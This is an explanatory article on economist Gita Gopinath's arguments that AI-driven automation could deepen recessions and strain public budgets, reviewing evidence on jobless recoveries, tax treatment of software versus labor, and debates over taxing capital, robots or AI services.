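# Gita Gopinath on taxes and public spending in response to AI-driven automation

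## What has Gopinath argued about AI, jobs and public budgets?

Gita Gopinath is an economist at Harvard University, known academically for her work on the dollar and exchange rates. She spent more than six years at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), first as chief economist and then as First Deputy Managing Director, its second-highest post, before returning to Harvard in the autumn of 2025. Since 2023 she has argued that AI could quickly put many people out of work, and that governments should prepare by changing how they tax firms and support the unemployed.

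Her argument depends on the terms "automation", which means technology that does work people used to do, and "labor share", which means the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest of national income goes to owners of capital. Automation can lower the labor share, because a firm that replaces a clerk with software pays less in wages and has more left for its shareholders or the software's maker. But it does not always do so, because cheaper production can raise demand, and firms may then hire people for other work.

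### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

In a June 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Gopinath said that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text and other content) could cause "substantial disruptions in labour markets". She pointed to manufacturing as a warning. Economists had expected workers laid off from car production lines to find better opportunities in other industries, which she called "a very bad assumption to make". In her view, the failure to match these workers with productive jobs fed the backlash against globalization after the 2008 financial crisis. She asked governments to strengthen safety nets and avoid tax policies that reward companies for replacing employees with machines. She did not think uncertainty justified delay. Prakash (2023), in *The IMF's No. 2 official says experts were wrong*, quotes her as saying that governments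 did not have "the luxury of time".

Later the same day she gave a lecture at the University of Glasgow, *The Power and Perils of the "Artificial Hand"* (2023), on the 300th anniversary of Adam Smith's birth. She cited a study in which customer-service agents became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant, but also raised the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry that AI might replace jobs without creating new and more productive work for people to move into. She mentioned tax only briefly, asking governments to check whether their tax systems favor replacing workers indiscriminately. Six months later, in *Harnessing AI for Global Good* (2023), an article for the IMF's magazine, she repeated the point in almost the same words, writing that governments should assess taxes "to ensure tax systems don't favor indiscriminate substitution of labor". The word "indiscriminate" suggests that she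 was not objecting to every machine that takes over a task.

In the magazine article, Gopinath also wrote that earlier waves of automation had mostly affected low-skill occupations, whereas AI would have a big impact on high-skill positions. AI can complement workers, as when a radiologist uses it to analyze medical images, or it can replace them. At least 60 percent of employment in economies such as the United States and Britain was in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with close to 40 percent in Brazil and South Africa and less than 30 percent in India. Poorer countries could still lose jobs despite their lower exposure, because rich countries could bring call-center work back from India and have AI do it.

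Gopinath discussed AI, jobs and public budgets most fully in *Crisis Amplifier?* (IMF, 2024), a speech she gave at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on May 30, 2024. She argued that AI could turn an ordinary recession into a deep and long one. She repeated the argument that November at a business conference in New York and in March 2026 on a Harvard panel. DeSmith's *From the Studio* reports on the panel and includes a transcript.

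At the Harvard panel, Gopinath said that most taxable income comes from labor, so a large fall in labor's share of income would leave governments unable to pay for their present programs unless they taxed capital income more. Panelist Carmen Reinhart, a former chief economist of the World Bank, replied that the fall was already under way in the United States. She said the American labor share had dropped by a little over 10 percent since the Second World War, and more steeply since the 2008 crisis, while public debt rose sharply.

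Faster growth could make that debt easier to carry, but Reinhart doubted that AI would raise long-run growth as much as enthusiasts expect. Outside the major wars and the Depression, American income per person had stayed close to its trend since 1790, even as railroads and the internet arrived. According to Bloomberg's description of Gopinath's 2026 interview on the podcast *Odd Lots*, she believes that high public debt, demographics and the AI industry's need for capital are together pushing up inflation. She also discussed AI and the debt burden with the economist Tyler Cowen in August 2026, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Gita Gopinath on Trade, Currencies, and Economic Transformation*. The program's summary of the episode does not list taxation among the topics.

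### The recession argument

Gopinath's argument about jobs is mainly about timing. In a good year, a firm can afford both to buy new technology and to keep the workers whose tasks it now does. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks and installs software that could do the work of 30 of them. While business is growing, the insurer has no pressing reason to dismiss anyone, so employment stays the same, although the clerks add less value than before. When a recession cuts profits, its managers look for savings, and those 30 jobs are an obvious place to start. When business recovers, the insurer can process as many claims as before with 70 clerks, so it does not rehire.

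If many firms behave this way, the economy goes through a jobless recovery, in which output grows again but employment does not. Gopinath's example is the period after the 2008 crisis, when American output and share prices recovered fairly quickly but unemployment stayed high for years and many former workers stopped looking for jobs.

She expects AI to enlarge this pattern because it can do a wider range of work, including skilled office work. In Geneva she estimated that AI could replace 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 20 percent in emerging markets and 18 percent in low-income countries. The figure for advanced economies is about half the 60 percent in her magazine article because the 60 percent also includes jobs that AI would help people do better. She gave no date by which the replacement might happen, and the jobs at risk will not necessarily be lost.

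The damage could then spread beyond the labor market. People without work fall behind on their debts, which hurts lenders. AI trading systems, facing a downturn unlike any in their training data, might all sell risky assets at once and drive prices down further. Companies that rely on AI forecasts to plan production might make a series of errors and cause shortages. Governments already carrying high debt would have less money to help workers and firms.

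Gopinath closed the speech by saying that she was describing "a significant risk, not making a prediction". Some coverage dropped that caution. Confino (2024), in *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*, opened by claiming that widespread replacement of workers "won't happen until a recession strikes". The article later quotes the milder remark that a lack of visible job losses now "doesn't mean you won't see an abrupt shift in a recession".

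### Evidence from past recessions

Gopinath's central statistic in the Geneva speech was that nearly 90 percent of American job losses from automation since the mid-1980s came in the first year of recessions. On the 2026 panel she put it at "around 85%". Her source is Jaimovich and Siu's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, revised 2018), but their measure is somewhat different.

Jaimovich and Siu classified American occupations as routine if the work follows well-defined procedures, as it does for secretaries, bank tellers and machine operators. Routine employment relative to population held roughly steady until the late 1980s, then fell about 25 percent (29 log points) from its 1990 peak to 2017. It dropped 3.5 percent between the 1990 peak and the trough of the 1991 recession, 6.2 percent in the two years around the 2001 trough and 11.3 percent in the two years around the 2009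 trough. Of the total decline, 88 percent came during recessions or within six months before or after them.

That period is longer than the first year of a recession. For the recession that lasted from December 2007 to June 2009, it covers about two and a half years. Gopinath's "first year" may come from Jaimovich and Siu's name for their measure, a "12 month window", which means the six months on either side of a recession. They also counted the decline of routine occupations, not jobs lost to automation. They relied on earlier research for the view that technology was the main reason for the decline, and offshoring also removed some of these jobs. It would be more accurate to say that nearly nine-tenths of the fall in routine employment came in and around recessions.

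Even so, the corrected figure supports much of her argument. After the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982, total employment relative to population began to grow again within six months of the trough. After those of 1991, 2001 and 2009, it took 17 to 23 months, though output recovered about as quickly as before. Jaimovich and Siu traced the whole difference to routine jobs, which came back after each recession before the late 1980s but not after later ones.

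It is harder to extend the argument from routine jobs to those exposed to AI. Jaimovich and Siu found that high-skill, non-routine occupations either did not shrink in recessions or recovered soon afterwards. Their examples include financial analysts, computer programmers and economists, who do the kind of skilled office work that Gopinath expects AI to reach. Because there is no past record of these workers' job losses being concentrated in recessions, she is reasoning by analogy from bank tellers to analysts. The analogy is plausible, since a firm's motive for delaying layoffs in good years does not obviously depend on the worker's skill, but the American data do not establish it.

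When firms automate is also in some doubt. Gopinath says in her general account that they automate before a recession, but she describes many firms automating instead of rehiring in the years after 2008. Research offers some support for both. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, found that firms' use of information technology, like their use of other capital, rises in good times and falls in bad ones. They also cite work by Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, who found that employers raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more in places that the 2008 recession hit harder, a sign that firms were reorganizing during the slump.

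The main finding of Graetz and Michaels fits Gopinath's argument less well. In Geneva she said that the jobless recovery after 2008 was the most severe ever in both the United States and Western Europe, and that the loss of routine jobs drove almost all of it. Graetz and Michaels tested whether the American pattern holds elsewhere, using data on 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. If technology causes jobless recoveries, employment should have recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, and most slowly in industries with much routine work. This happened in the United States. Across the developed countries as a group, employment recoveries did not become significantly slower, although output recoveries did, and industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots fared no worse than others.

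These results are limited because the data are annual and stop in 2011, so they cover only the first two years after the 2009 trough. On one alternative measure, which mildly supports Gopinath, industries that used more information technology had weaker job growth in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second. Still, other rich countries adopted much the same machines as the United States without the same jobless recoveries, which suggests that something particular to America also played a part. Graetz and Michaels mention the decline of unions as one possible cause. Another is the extension of unemployment benefits during recessions, which is awkward for Gopinath because she wants those benefits to be more generous.

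### AI's effects so far

Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist who sat on the 2026 panel, questioned whether AI resembles earlier automation. He said a factory robot is meant to replace a worker, whereas AI can in principle give less-skilled and less-experienced people access to experts' knowledge, which would raise what they can do and perhaps what they earn. Gopinath had allowed for something similar in her 2023 example of a radiologist. But Rodrik did not expect this outcome under present institutions, which leave the direction of the technology to the large companies that develop it. He thought that if governments handled AI badly, the harm could be many times greater than that of earlier trade and automation shocks. He and Gopinath disagree less about the danger than about whether it comes from the technology itself or from how employers choose to use it.

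Current data cannot settle the matter. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that gives their own views, not the central bank's. They judged the effects on the labor market so far to be "small and somewhat mixed". AI appears to have had some effect on early-career workers and on a few narrow occupations, while most firms still use it lightly or not at all. The authors think most of the transition probably lies ahead.

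If Gopinath is right, AI should have only small effects on jobs when there is no recession. The effects would also be small if AI never replaced many workers. The two possibilities would produce different results only in a downturn, so her argument is hard to refute before one happens, and the absence of mass layoffs should not count as much evidence for or against it.

### Her recommendations in outline

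In Geneva, Gopinath advised governments to reconsider corporate tax incentives that favor automation over people, though she said she was not calling for a special tax on AI. She also advised them to spend more on education and training, and to make unemployment insurance (temporary payments to eligible people who have lost their jobs) broader and more generous. She suggested they consider wage insurance, a temporary payment to displaced workers who take new jobs at lower pay. For markets and supply chains, she recommended closer supervision of how financial firms use AI, and tests of how companies' AI models would perform in events unlike any in their training data. She also wanted governments to track AI adoption and work through a range of scenarios so that they would not be "flying blind" in the next recession.

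She pointed to new and forthcoming IMF research for her advice on taxes and unemployment insurance. The most closely related work is a June 2024 IMF staff note, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*. Gopinath gave feedback and guidance on the note but did not write it, and it does not state the IMF's official views. Its findings are evidence for her proposals, but she may not share all its recommendations.

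Her 2026 remarks on capital income are more conditional than the Geneva proposals. She said higher taxes on capital would become necessary if AI pushed the labor share down much further. The case for better unemployment insurance does not depend on such a decline, since a recession could put many people out of work well before a large shift in national income appeared in the statistics.

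## Do tax systems favor machines over workers?

The claim that the tax system favors automation can mean that governments tax income from capital more lightly than income from work, or that they put lower taxes on purchases that replace workers than on a firm's other purchases. Either can be true without the other. For example, a country could tax profits more heavily than wages and still let firms write off software faster than offices.

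In her 2024 Geneva speech, Gopinath asked governments not to "inefficiently favor automation over people". Her evidence compared taxes on different types of assets, though the phrase sounds like a comparison of capital with labor. According to the text the IMF published, she said that several countries taxed labor-replacing software and hardware less than assets that tend to complement workers. She named Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong. AI for Good, the summit she was addressing, later published a summary that referred to "many tax systems" instead of "several countries".

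Gopinath conceded that the tax advantage could make sense if automation brought society large enough benefits beyond the firm's profit, but she thought this questionable given the risk of prolonged job losses in a downturn. She did not estimate those benefits, and economists who defend the tax breaks also have trouble doing so.

### Measuring the tax on an investment

Firms can deduct what they spend on an asset from their taxable profit, and the deduction is worth more the sooner they take it. Economists therefore compare how assets are taxed using the marginal effective tax rate (METR). This is the share of the pre-tax return that goes to tax, after accounting for deductions, on an investment that leaves investors with exactly the return they require.

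An invented example shows how it works. Suppose investors require a return r of 5 percent and the tax rate t is 25 percent. The asset loses a fraction d of its value each year. The present value of the firm's deductions, per dollar invested, is z, which equals 1 if the firm deducts the whole cost at once and less if it must wait. Leaving aside inflation and shareholders' own taxes, the return p that the asset must earn before tax, after making good its wear, is:

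p = (r + d)(1 − tz)/(1 − t) − d

METR = (p − r)/p

For an office building with d = 3 percent and z = 0.5, p is 6.33 percent and the METR is about 21 percent. For software with d = 33 percent and z = 0.85, p is 6.9 percent and the METR is about 28 percent. Full expensing lets a firm deduct the whole cost of an investment in the year it is made, so z is 1, p equals r and the METR is zero.

Software bears the higher rate even though its deductions come sooner, because it wears out in a few years and the firm loses a little to delayed deductions each time it buys a replacement. If deductions matched each asset's true loss of value, both METRs would be 25 percent, so the rules in the example slightly favor the building and slightly penalize the software. A small increase in z for software, from 0.85 to 0.9, would reverse the order by lowering its METR to about 20 percent, below the building's.

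A firm with a METR of zero can still pay tax. At a 25 percent tax rate, a firm that expenses $100 of software saves $25 in tax immediately, so it has put up only $75. It then keeps 75 percent of what the software earns, which gives it the same rate of return as it would have without the tax. The government in effect holds a one-quarter stake in the investment and collects a quarter of the windfall if the software turns out to be very profitable.

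### The IMF staff's comparison of countries

The research behind Gopinath's list appears in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), the staff note on which she gave feedback. The note compares the METRs on purchased software and on computer hardware with the METR on buildings in 85 economies. It assumes that shareholders' money (equity) pays for every investment, so tax relief on interest doesn't affect the comparison.

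Most economies tax software and hardware more than buildings. The six Gopinath named are exceptions. Elsewhere, and especially in developing countries, corporate tax works somewhat like a tax on automation, and Brollo and colleagues warn that it could hold back the use of AI. Ordinary depreciation rules can produce this result without any government planning it, as the invented example shows. Gopinath was right to say "several countries", but she did not tell her audience that most countries do the opposite.

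The recent trend fits her concern better. Among countries that changed their rules between 2017 and 2022, the median country's tax treatment became more generous relative to buildings by about 0.8 percentage points for software and about 3 points for hardware. The United States introduced full expensing for both in 2018, and Germany did something similar in 2021. Purchased patents and trademarks already had a tax advantage over buildings in almost every country in the data, probably because governments want to encourage innovation.

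### Does software replace workers?

A tax advantage for software favors automation only if software replaces workers. Brollo and colleagues rely on an estimate by the economists Aum and Shin that the elasticity of substitution between software and labor is 1.7. When software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, then, firms use about 1.7 percent more software per worker. Any value above 1 implies that as software gets cheaper, the share of spending that goes to wages rather than software falls. Employment need not fall, since lower costs can raise sales.

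The evidence that hardware replaces workers is weaker. Studies from the 1990s found that computers replaced low-skilled workers but complemented high-skilled ones. Gopinath described both the favored software and hardware as "labor substituting", which goes further than the staff note. Brollo and colleagues cite research showing that machinery and equipment in general tend to complement labor, although that category includes industrial robots.

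Tax law groups assets into broad categories, so a program that answers customers' calls in place of staff and one that helps staff answer them both count as purchased software. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge that assets within one category may differ greatly in how they affect workers, and that generative AI includes both tools that replace workers and tools that assist them. A firm that pays a monthly fee for an AI service owns no software to depreciate and generally deducts the fee as a running cost, so the METR on purchased software matters less to that firm than to firms that buy their systems outright.

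Buildings are also an imperfect benchmark. Offices and shops give people somewhere to work, but a warehouse may be full of robots. A tax gap between software and buildings may also reflect harsh treatment of buildings as much as favorable treatment of software, since many countries make firms write off buildings over decades.

### The United States after the 2025 tax law

When Brollo and colleagues wrote, the United States was phasing out full expensing. Firms could immediately deduct the full cost of equipment and software from 2018 to 2022, but only 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and the share was due to reach zero in 2027. The staff's country ranking used 2022 rules, and the American advantage it showed was already shrinking when Gopinath spoke.

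Congress then reversed course in the 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which made full expensing permanent for most equipment and software that firms acquired after January 19, 2025 (IRS 2026). The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). They are METRs for corporations that invest shareholders' money, and the "before" column uses the 40 percent deduction in force in 2025.

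| Asset | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 24.5% | 7.8% |
| Custom software | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Equipment | 16.1% | 9.3% |
| Factory buildings | 27.9% | 7.8% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Training specific to the firm | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Research and development | −13.7% | −30.3% |

The rate on software is above zero because these METRs include shareholders' taxes on dividends and capital gains. If a corporation borrows the whole cost instead, the METR on software is minus 23.3 percent, which amounts to a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) explains that firms deduct the interest they pay, while lenders owe tax on only a limited part of it.

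Gopinath's American example is therefore stronger than in 2024 if software is compared with shops, offices and hospitals. Packaged software was only about 2 points below them just before the law and is now 19 points below. Factories, however, are now taxed about as lightly as software. Their tax break is temporary. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Publishes Notice Providing Interim Guidance on Special Depreciation Allowance* (2026) notes that the building must enter service before 2031. The accounting firm Cherry Bekaert adds that the break excludes space used for offices, research or software development.

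Training may be a better comparison than buildings because it clearly makes workers more useful. American firms could already deduct training costs immediately, and packaged software had a much higher METR than training until the 2025 law made them equal. By this comparison, the law removed a disadvantage for software rather than giving it an advantage over workers.

AI developers gained from another provision. Steptoe's *Summary of Significant Provisions of the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) explains that firms can again deduct domestic research costs immediately but must spread foreign research costs over 15 years. A separate research tax credit pushes the METR on research well below zero.

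The Congressional Research Service expects these changes to have a modest effect on investment. Its central estimate is that the expensing provisions lower the cost of capital for business assets by 2.3 percent and raise investment by 1.4 percent.

### Is capital taxed less than labor?

Brollo and colleagues compared taxes on capital and labor as a whole using average tax rates, meaning total tax paid on a kind of income divided by that income. In advanced economies the two rates were similar in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher. The rate on capital fell markedly in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan, while in France and Italy the gap grew mainly because the rate on labor rose. Developing economies generally tax capital more than labor, though they tax both lightly, partly because their personal income taxes reach fewer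 people.

The size of the gap depends on which taxes the authors count. They assigned corporate tax to capital and social security contributions to labor, and split personal income tax between the two. They left out property and wealth taxes, which are not closely related to a firm's decision to automate. Including them would raise the tax rate on capital and narrow the gap.

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They put the effective tax on labor at 25.5 percent, counting income tax, payroll tax and an allowance for benefits that workers value at less than their cost. They found that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation rules accounted for about half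 of the decline between 2000 and the 2010s.

They then asked how far these rates were from the best ones. In their model, production consists of many tasks, ranked by how much better people are at them than machines. Firms automate up to the task where a machine and a worker cost the same. Automating that last task saves the firm almost nothing, but it puts someone out of work. If labor taxes and flaws in the labor market have already made employment too low, society loses more from the lost job than it gains from the machine. Acemoglu calls such automation "so-so automation".

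The best tax rates in the model are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital. Under these rates, employment would be 4.02 percent higher than under the tax system of the 2010s, when the capital tax was 10 percent, and workers' share of income would be 0.78 percentage points larger. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equal to a 0.38 percent rise in consumption. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives today's capital tax rate as 5 percent and reports a 4 percent employment gain from leaving "the current system", but that gain was estimated from the 10 percent rate. The model's logic suggests a larger gain from a 5 percent start.

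The optimum depends heavily on how much less people would save if governments taxed capital more. Acemoglu and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 0.65, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the after-tax return cuts the supply of capital by 0.65 percent. Robert Hall, who discussed the paper at its presentation, thought this extremely low. He suggested that if the supply were infinitely elastic, the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent, which is the rate Acemoglu and colleagues found for the 2010s. Eric Zwick pointed to earlier elasticity estimates of between 6 and 14. Acemoglu replied that the best studies found about 0.7, though he called the evidence noisy, and Restrepo said that their employment and welfare results held at higher values. Lawrence Katz objected that if American workers have lost bargaining power, the labor-market flaw that justifies taxing labor less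 may have shrunk. The measured gap between the tax rates is therefore better supported than the 4.02 percent figure.

### Michel's rebuttal

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), the tax-policy analyst Adam Michel rejected the whole account. He denied that American workers have been losing out to capital, citing figures that put labor's share of net income close to its long-run average of 69 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues had reported that labor's share fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017, but they looked only at private business outside farming and did not subtract depreciation. Michel's net measure leaves out the money firms must spend replacing worn-out assets, and this difference matters more as firms buy more short-lived software.

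Michel's main argument on taxes is that firms deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so full expensing treats machines equally and is not a subsidy. Garrett Watson had made the same point for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. Michel says the tax code still treats one asset unfairly, the non-manufacturing building. This is the same gap that worries Gopinath, but he would close it by letting firms write off buildings faster.

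Michel also argues that the 5 percent figure is low largely because it doesn't account for timing, since expensing brings deductions forward and leaves more tax to pay later. Zwick had raised the related problem that Acemoglu and colleagues inferred the corporate rate partly from tax actually paid, which falls temporarily when firms take early deductions. But the Congressional Research Service also finds low rates using a different method. It starts from the statutory 21 percent rate, discounts future deductions, and gets METRs of 1.8 percent on software and 3.3 percent on equipment for corporations with a typical mix of debt and equity.

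Michel's own comparison relies mostly on average and top rates. He reports that the average federal tax on labor is 17 percent by the US Treasury's estimate, while average effective rates on investment generally fall between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. The investment rates include tax on very profitable investments, which full expensing does not exempt. They are a fair guide to how much tax owners of capital pay overall. The METR, which is low, is the better guide for a firm deciding whether to buy one more piece of software that will barely pay for itself.

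Even when a firm gets equal deductions for wages and software, workers and investors can owe different taxes. A worker owes income and payroll tax on a wage, whereas an investor who earns just the required return on expensed software owes little. Michel considers this correct because people save out of already-taxed wages, so taxing the ordinary return on those savings taxes the same earnings twice. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax that return to pay for lower taxes on work. Here the two sides disagree more about whether governments should tax saving at all than about what the rates are.

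### Have these tax breaks cost jobs?

At the discussion of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, Olivier Blanchard, a former IMF chief economist, was disappointed by how little direct evidence there was that relative taxes affect automation. Most of the existing evidence comes from "bonus depreciation", the partial or full expensing that American governments introduced from 2002 onward. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared counties whose industries stood to gain much from it with those whose industries stood to gain little. Investment rose 3.3 percent more in the favored counties and employment 2 percent more, while wages did not change. Zwick and James Mahon found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break also paid out more in wages.

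These results count against the idea that cheaper equipment generally destroys jobs, though some of the extra jobs may have been drawn from other counties. Tuzel and Zhang found that firms responding to the incentives hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones. The equipment in these studies mostly predates generative AI, and the skilled workers who benefited are among those whose jobs Gopinath expects AI to threaten.

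## Should governments tax AI, or tax capital income more?

People debating automation often confuse three tax policies. If the government removes a tax break for automation, an insurer that buys software to process claims must deduct the cost over several years instead of all at once. Under an automation tax, the insurer pays an extra charge because the software replaces clerks. Under a higher general tax on capital income, the insurer and its shareholders pay more on profits, dividends and capital gains, whether the money came from software or from higher premiums.

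Removing tax breaks and taxing automation both change what firms buy. A capital income tax mainly raises revenue and may hardly affect automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a short proof. If a firm earns profit π and the government takes a share t, the owners keep (1 − t)π. The amount of automation that maximizes π also maximizes (1 − t)π, so the owners get less money but replace just as many workers. A charge on each automated task would change their choice. The proof holds only if firms can deduct every cost as they incur it. If deductions are delayed, a higher profit tax also raises the marginal effective tax rate (METR) and discourages investment of all kinds.

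### Gopinath's position in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Gopinath wanted governments to reconsider tax breaks for automation but did not call for a special tax on AI. In March 2026 she said that if the labor share fell sharply, current programs would be unaffordable without higher taxes on capital income. But according to DeSmith's transcript, she also saw "good reasons" to keep those taxes low.

This adds a condition to her earlier position without reversing it, since a person can reject a tax meant to slow automation and still accept one meant to replace lost revenue. She did not say how far the labor share would have to fall or how high the tax should be. In the June 2024 IMF staff note, Brollo and colleagues went further. They advised countries to strengthen capital income taxes without waiting for the labor share to fall, though they thought the need would be greater if AI proved disruptive.

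Gopinath also prefers a capital income tax to a wealth tax, because governments can collect it more predictably than a one-off levy on fortunes. The two taxes also treat investors differently depending on their returns. Suppose two investors each own $1 million. One earns 2 percent a year, and the other earns 20 percent from a company with few competitors. A 1 percent wealth tax takes $10,000 from each, which is half of the first investor's income and a twentieth of the second's. A 30 percent capital income tax takes $6,000 from the first and $60,000 from the second. If AI produces a few extremely profitable companies, a capital income tax will tax those profits more effectively than a wealth tax.

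The weakness of taxing capital income is that investors usually owe nothing on a rising share price until they sell. The founder of an AI company worth $50 billion may have little taxable income, but an annual wealth tax would apply to the shares even if the founder hadn't sold them. Gopinath acknowledged that capital is hard to tax and that current taxes on it have "a lot of leakages".

### The case against an automation tax

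Brollo and colleagues start from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under this result, even a government without ideal taxes should avoid distorting firms' production choices and should instead tax what people earn and spend.

Suppose clerks process the insurer's claims for $3 million a year and software could do it for $2 million. A $1.5 million tax on the software would lead the insurer to keep the clerks. If they could do equally valuable work elsewhere, the tax would cost the country $1 million a year. Without the tax, the insurer would switch to software, and the government could tax part of the gain to compensate the clerks.

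The same principle implies that every asset should face the same METR, so software should not get tax breaks. Gopinath's two positions in 2024 are therefore consistent. The principle also implies that the many countries that tax software more than buildings should stop doing so.

The argument assumes that the clerks find other work and that the government has good ways to compensate them. Economists who defend an automation tax usually dispute one of these assumptions.

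Some economists support a special tax on automation because the labor market adjusts slowly. In the model of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, a robot tax can discourage "so-so automation", which saves firms little but puts people out of work. Brollo and colleagues add that the special tax is best only if the government cannot freely change its general taxes. Otherwise, taxing capital more relative to labor is enough. A capital tax slows automation if it makes machines more expensive to use. *The AI Layoff Trap* seems to contradict this, but it analyzes a tax on pure profit, which does not slow automation.

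Credit constraints are another reason to tax automation. A dismissed clerk who cannot borrow has to cut spending sharply while searching or retraining, and slower automation would spread these losses over time. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found that this justifies taxing automation during a transition but not in the long run, because the tax only holds back production once workers have moved to other jobs.

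The remaining argument concerns wage inequality. A government with no better way to redistribute income can tax robots to support the wages of workers who compete with them. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best rate at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price. On a $100,000 robot that is at most $3,700, too little to stop a firm from buying one that clearly saves money. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, found that if the government also pays everyone a lump-sum rebate, it should tax robots only while automation is partial.

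It is unclear whether these results apply to AI. Robots mostly replace people in middle-skilled routine jobs, so taxing robots narrows the gap between the middle and the top but widens the one between the middle and the bottom. AI could affect workers at many skill levels, and Brollo and colleagues think either a tax or a subsidy could be justified. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, which its authors think could happen soon.

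Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, modeled an American economy in which automation displaces unskilled workers. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the best robot tax is zero under their main assumptions. They compared only long-run outcomes, so their result does not conflict with Beraja and Zorzi's case for a temporary tax.

### The IMF staff's simulation

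Brollo and colleagues tested a temporary automation tax in a model economy with two sectors that are identical except that one automates faster. They assumed that the productivity of labor-replacing machines in that sector quadruples by 2030, which reduces employment there by 20 percent over about 15 years. They chose a shock of this size to match a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of working time by 2030.

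In the long run, workers as a group are better off. Wages end up about 15 percent higher because the economy produces more, and the other sector hires enough people to bring unemployment below its starting level. But the transition hurts workers. Firms advertise fewer jobs because they may have to retrain the people they hire from the shrinking sector, so people spend longer out of work. Workers in the model cannot fully insure themselves against losing a job, which cuts their consumption by 20 to 30 percent.

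The paper then compares two ways for the government to fund extra unemployment benefits during the transition: a temporary tax on the labor-replacing machines and a temporary tax on wages. The automation tax slows the replacement of workers, so unemployment rises less, but it also lowers productivity and average wages over the 15 years. People are worse off with the automation tax than with the wage tax when moving workers between sectors costs little, but better off when it costs a lot, even if the government places no value on redistribution.

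The comparison leaves out obvious alternatives, such as borrowing the money or raising the general capital income tax, so the simulation does not show that an automation tax would be better than either.

Timing the tax would be harder in Gopinath's recession scenario than in the model. To slow automation, a government would have to introduce the tax during the good years, before it could see how many jobs were at risk. If it waited for the layoffs, the firms would already own the software.

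### Practical objections

Despite the simulation, Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI. Tax law's broad asset categories do not separate tools that replace workers from tools that help them, so lawmakers would struggle to define what to tax. Companies would relabel taxed assets as untaxed ones or run their AI from abroad. The tax could also slow productivity growth, even in jobs where AI helps people do more.

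Gopinath's proposal to remove tax breaks avoids part of this problem. Lawmakers could treat existing categories such as software and buildings more evenly without having to define labor-replacing AI. The policy would still be blunt because those categories are so broad.

A tax on layoffs would not require a definition of AI. Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have argued for one, reasoning that a firm that dismisses workers leaves others to pay for their unemployment benefits. Brollo and colleagues object that it can discourage hiring and lower firms' productivity, so they find it less attractive in the long run.

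### Proposals to tax robots, computing power and AI services

Calls for a special tax have continued despite these objections. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes, quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson as calling a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. By October, Brookings had published *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), in which Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur review the proposals.

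In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor taxing AI services that people buy for their own use, such as a chatbot subscription or delivery by robot, but oppose taxing robots, computing hardware and other things firms use to produce. They compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the Industrial Revolution. Their position is close to the Diamond-Mirrlees principle. The article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

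Under their version of a token tax, a family would pay tax on its chatbot use, but an insurer would pay none for using a chatbot to process claims. The tax would raise money without discouraging the insurer from replacing its clerks. Gates's proposal is also called a token tax, but he wants it to discourage replacement, so it would have to fall on businesses.

### How much would a lower labor share hurt public budgets?

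Gopinath's case for higher capital income taxes rests on a claim about revenue. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimated the revenue effect for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. If a country taxes labor at rate τL and capital at rate τK, and its labor share falls by d, tax revenue as a share of output falls by (τL − τK) × d. With invented rates of 35 percent on labor and 20 percent on capital, a 5-point fall in the labor share lowers revenue by 0.75 percent of output.

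In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows 12 percent. If public services grow as fast as people's demand for them, the budget deficit still rises by nearly 1 percent of output. If governments instead keep the amount of services the same, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of output, because services become a smaller share of the economy.

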